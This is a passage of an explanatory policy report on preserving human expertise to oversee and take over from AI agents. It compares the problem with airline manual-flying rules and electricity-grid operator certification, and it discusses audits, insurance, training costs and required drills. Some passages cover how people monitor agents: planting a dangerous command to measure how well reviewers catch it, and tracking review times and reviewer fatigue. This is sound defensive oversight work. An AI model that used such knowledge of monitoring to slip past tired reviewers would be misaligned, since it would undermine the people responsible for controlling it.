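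Drills keep existing operators in practice but do not replace those who leave. The company also has to keep some training posts, even when agents could do the trainees' work more cheaply, so that it has experts in six years. Meanwhile, experienced staff can write down what they know, especially the reasons for odd settings and the remedies that have failed. Someone other than the author should then use the notes in a drill, because untested notes go out of date, like the wiki that Amazon says misled one of its engineers. Experts may also hold back if they expect their notes to train their replacement, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse, so a promise of continued employment would probably improve the notes more than a new template would.

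### Which proposals researchers have tested

Mitchell and colleagues set out a long inventory of measures for the developers of agents and the organisations that deploy them. They mark a few as their own new ideas and take the rest from earlier research, most of it on other kinds of automation. This table sorts the main ones that a deployer could adopt:

| Evidence | Measures |
|---|---|
| Experiments with other kinds of automation | Returning to manual work for a time; deciding before seeing the machine's answer |
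| Used to measure oversight, but not shown to improve it | Planting known errors; tracking review times and how often people overrule the system |
| Recommended from earlier research, without a trial on people who oversee agents | Regular work without AI; retraining; enforced breaks; shared shifts; learning to recognise one's own fatigue; separate roles; rewards for careful review |
| New and untested | Tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise; tracking whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire |

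In a recent study of permission requests, Anthropic planted a dangerous command in each session. The study measured how badly people reviewed the requests but did not test ways to improve their reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error should get a break, a rotation or retraining. This is reasonable, but nobody has shown that it helps reviewers of agents catch more errors.

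They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers might then change their behaviour to score well, for example by waiting a minute before clicking because they know that fast approvals look bad. Scheduled breaks and rotations avoid this problem and do not depend on tired people noticing that they are tired.

### Airline pilots and manual flying

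Airlines have dealt with the same problem for decades. The FAA safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that continuous use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. The European regulator, EASA (2013), issued similar advice.

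FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) was more specific, asking airlines to encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand occasionally, with the captain judging when it was safe. It advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless an airline had scientific evidence for the number. Avoiding quotas is sensible because they could push a tired crew to fly by hand in bad weather. But without a number, an inspector cannot easily say that an airline does too little. The current guidance, FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), repeats the advice and states that the guidance does not have the force of law.

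US federal regulations require airline pilots to train in an advanced simulator, according to *Pilots* in the eCFR, a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the regulations. Every 24 months, pilots must practise flying slowly by hand, coping without a reliable speed reading, flying a departure and arrival manually, and recovering from a stall and other dangerous positions. Every 36 months, they must practise recovering from a bounced landing. A pilot who has not done this training may not serve, so the rule is much easier to enforce than the advice on everyday flying.

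The advice was weakly enforced. Auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines for the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016). Only two of the airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers admitted that its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. The FAA had not checked whether its 2013 alert had increased manual flying. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to confirm it.

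There is stronger evidence that practice matters than that the advice increased it. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The study recommends special training or rotation between long and short routes. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that long experience cannot make up for a lack of recent practice.

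For computer operators, thinking skills matter more than skill at handling controls. Casner and colleagues' *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) found that pilots who used automation kept their instrument scanning and aircraft control skills reasonably well. Whether they kept the thinking skills needed for manual flight seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. An operator who follows an agent's reasoning closely may therefore keep these thinking skills better than one who waits for an alarm.

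Pilots are poor judges of their own skill. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General describes a 2010 test of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4. For the same reason, the survey of 5,650 people in RASG-PA's safety advisory *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) cannot show how much manual skill pilots have lost, although respondents agreed that pilots can lose it without regular practice.

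Predictable drills can also give false comfort. The same auditors cite a NASA study that found responses practised in scripted airline training may not carry over to real flights. One examiner told them that most pilots turn on the autopilot as soon as they can during an evaluation, to avoid mistakes. FAA guidance now recommends mixing in unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. A database drill would need similar surprises, such as an incomplete backup.

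None of this shows that either the advice or the simulator rule has reduced accidents. The auditors finished before airlines had to comply with the rule in 2019, so their criticisms do not apply to the rule's results.

### Certified operators on the electricity grid

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed without its operators realising, and nobody declared an emergency while there was still time to intervene. The official inquiry recommended better training and certification for operators.

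The resulting rules are much stricter than the FAA's advice on manual flying. NERC writes reliability rules for the North American grid. Its standard *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires organisations that coordinate the grid, balance supply with demand or run transmission lines to put a certified operator in every post that controls the main grid in real time. Candidates earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training. A trainee may work at such a post under supervision, but the certified operator keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the work (NERC, 2010). A company could use the same arrangement for AI agents if the responsible operator had time to supervise them.

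Certification covers general knowledge, so the rules also require training for each operator's own job. In 2010 the US energy regulator, FERC, approved standards that require a training programme, a check that each operator can perform their tasks, and emergency training for all operators. FERC also told NERC to write training requirements for staff at local transmission control centres, whom the earlier standards had left out. Under NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, each organisation keeps a list of the real-time tasks that affect reliability and a record of who took which course and when, and inspectors can ask to see both.

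The staffing rule is easy to enforce because a violation is easy to recognise. An earlier version of the rule, NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (2011), treats any failure to staff a real-time post with someone who holds a valid certificate as a violation. US law allows fines of more than $1 million a day for breaking reliability standards. Some companies wanted permission to use uncertified staff in an emergency while they moved from their main control centre to a backup. NERC refused, arguing that companies could abuse the exception. A company that dropped its review rules in every outage would have the same problem.

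Inspectors can check a certificate or a training date more easily than an operator's judgement. The rule already required certified operators in September 2011, when a technician's mistake in Arizona started a blackout that cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in the south-western United States and Mexico. Investigators found that grid operators had lacked an adequate view of conditions outside their own areas. One blackout does not show that certification is useless. Any improvement since 2003 would be hard to attribute to certification, however, because regulators made many other reliability rules mandatory at about the same time. The grid is therefore a good example of an enforceable rule, but it provides much weaker evidence of the rule's effects.

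### Where the comparison with IT breaks down

Running a company's databases requires no general licence. Cloud vendors sell certificates in their own products, but employers can ignore them, and no regulator can ban an incompetent database administrator from the occupation. A rule like the grid's would first need an exam, an examining body and a legal definition of the posts it covered.

The exam would be hard to write because systems differ so much between companies and change so quickly. A pilot qualified on one type of aircraft can fly another airline's aircraft of that type with fairly little extra training, and the physics of electricity is the same in every control room. Two payment companies may use different databases, cloud providers and emergency procedures, and either might replace half of them within three years. An exam on general principles would leave out the local knowledge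 that matters most in a crisis, such as which fraud report still uses an old column. Simulators present a similar problem, because manufacturers can spread the cost of an aircraft simulator over many airlines, whereas each company has to build a realistic copy of its own service and keep it up to date.

The grid's task list is much easier to adapt to other organisations than its certificate, because each organisation writes its own list. The payment company's list might include restoring the customer database, reversing a faulty release, suspending every agent and switching to a second payment provider. Without needing a national licence, the company could check each year which operators can do each task unaided. If only one person can restore the database, it can train another.

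Aviation and the grid also show that supervising machines can be a good job. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, found that generative AI is moving professional and technical workers from doing tasks to supervising them. It contrasts operators in nuclear power and aerospace, whose jobs are generally considered interesting and well paid, with operators of industrial machines, who often earn less and are harder to recruit. Reviewing an agent's output could resemble either job, depending on how much diagnosis the company leaves to people. If the work is dull, the people most able to take over from the agent will probably be among the first to leave. The study recommends designing jobs so that workers can learn and be promoted, and training them in judgement and expertise.

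### Audits, shared incident reports and insurance

Outsiders can press a company to keep its operators able to take over when its managers would rather save the money. An independent auditor could ask for the owner of a randomly chosen agent, phone that person at night and see how long it takes to suspend the agent. This would show more than a policy stating that every agent has an owner. The aviation auditors found that the airline's promise of manual flying in "low-threat" environments was empty by asking its managers whether such flights ever happened. Auditors of AI agents may be less independent, since companies usually choose and pay them, and an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business.

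Shared incident reports would let companies learn from each other's failures. FAA guidance recommends that airlines check their manual flying policies against flight data and voluntary reports from crews. NASA runs a separate national system for confidential reports, and pilots who use it gain some protection from penalties for accidental violations. No reporting system for AI has the same coverage. The public databases rely mostly on news reports, while Anthropic's October 2026 account of its models' actions on real websites covers only one company. A useful report on an agent's failure would record who took over, how long it took them, and when they had last practised. Companies will hesitate to publish this because customers could use it in court and attackers could learn from it. A neutral body could reduce both risks by removing names and delaying publication.

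Insurers can charge companies more if they are poorly prepared. For example, an insurer could offer a lower premium to a company that passed a recovery drill with its AI agents switched off. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched the same year with a plan to combine a standard for AI agents, audits against it and insurance. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to insure an AI system's results to become a major source of competitive advantage, and they urge investors to value companies partly by their ability to absorb rare, severe losses.

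Insurers may also decline to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A company that knows its policy has such an exclusion has a stronger reason to prepare. Insurers that do cover the risk struggle to price it because they have few loss records and a vendor can change the model during a policy. Unlike car crashes, which are mostly independent, losses from one faulty model release could also hit thousands of customers at once. For now, insurance seems more likely to influence companies through the questions insurers ask than through accurate prices.

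### Why companies train too few people

A company can be strongly tempted to leave training to competitors even when training is worthwhile. Suppose a trainee costs the payment company $60,000 a year more than their work is worth, so six years of training cost $360,000. Once qualified, an expert is worth $50,000 a year more than their salary. If 8% of experts leave the occupation each year, as in the earlier staffing model, each works for 12.5 years on average and produces a gain of $625,000. Ignoring interest, this is $265,000 more than the training cost.

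Now suppose half of the new experts move to other companies as soon as they qualify. The payment company's expected gain per trainee falls to $312,500, so it loses an average of $47,500 on each one, while the other companies gain experts without paying to train them.

The problem is smaller for local knowledge, such as why the payment company set an odd limit in 2019, because competitors won't pay extra for it as they would for an understanding of databases. Trainees could also bear part of the cost by accepting lower pay, though few could afford to give up $60,000 a year. Some employers instead make staff repay training costs if they leave early. This can trap people in bad jobs, and California has restricted such contracts since January 2026.

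Timing makes the decision worse. Suppose the company closes ten training posts and saves $600,000 a year. Once its experts have dwindled, it has a 2% chance each year of an outage that costs an extra $50 million because nobody knows how to end it. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so the cut was a mistake. But the chance of getting through five of those years without such an outage is

$$0.98^5 \approx 90\%.$$

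A manager who runs the department for those five years will therefore probably see $3 million in savings and no loss. The manager's successor may have to deal with the outage, and investigators may blame the engineer on call. These figures are invented, and a company that could lose less might be right to close the posts. But when disasters are rare, a company can learn very little from several good years about whether closing the posts was right.

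### Staffing rules, training funds and required drills

A staffing rule could require operators of critical services to keep a minimum number of qualified people on each shift. It would stop companies from undercutting one another by leaving posts empty, and the grid shows that regulators can enforce such a rule. In IT, however, the rule would need a definition of "qualified", and a company could meet it with people who hold a certificate but have not repaired anything for years. A fixed minimum would also force a company that had simplified its systems to employ more people than it needed. Staffing every night shift would be especially expensive for small companies.

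A shared training fund deals more directly with poaching. Every company in the industry pays in, and those that train people receive a subsidy. In the example above, a $50,000 subsidy for each new expert would turn the company's loss of $47,500 into a small gain. The fund would not have to cover the full $360,000, although it would also subsidise companies that would have trained people anyway. Catalini and colleagues make a related argument for public investment in training and in the tools people need to check AI's work.

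Training levies do not always work as intended. The United Kingdom introduced an apprenticeship levy on large employers in 2017, and apprenticeship starts in England fell by about a quarter in the following academic year. Many employers used the money to train existing staff instead of newcomers. An IT fund could avoid some of this by paying only for people new to the occupation, and only after they had repaired systems unaided in a test.

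A regulator could require drills and let companies decide how to pass them. For example, it could ask a payment company to show once a year that it can restore payments within four hours with its AI agents switched off. The company might do this with more staff, simpler systems or a contractor on call. The EU's DORA regulation already makes financial companies test their recovery plans at least yearly, so supervisors could require them to run one of those tests without agents. Companies would rightly object that drills take time and can cause outages, though they can run most drills on a copy of their systems. A more serious problem is that managers who know the date and the scenario will have their best people ready, so an outsider should choose both.

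For most services, required drills seem the best place to start because they directly test whether people can take over. But drills would not reveal a shortage of trainees in time. In the staffing model, a company that stops hiring still has 100 experts six years later and could pass a drill in each of those years. Regulators would therefore also need to ask how many people the company has in training. A training fund could help companies that cannot afford to train enough people alone.
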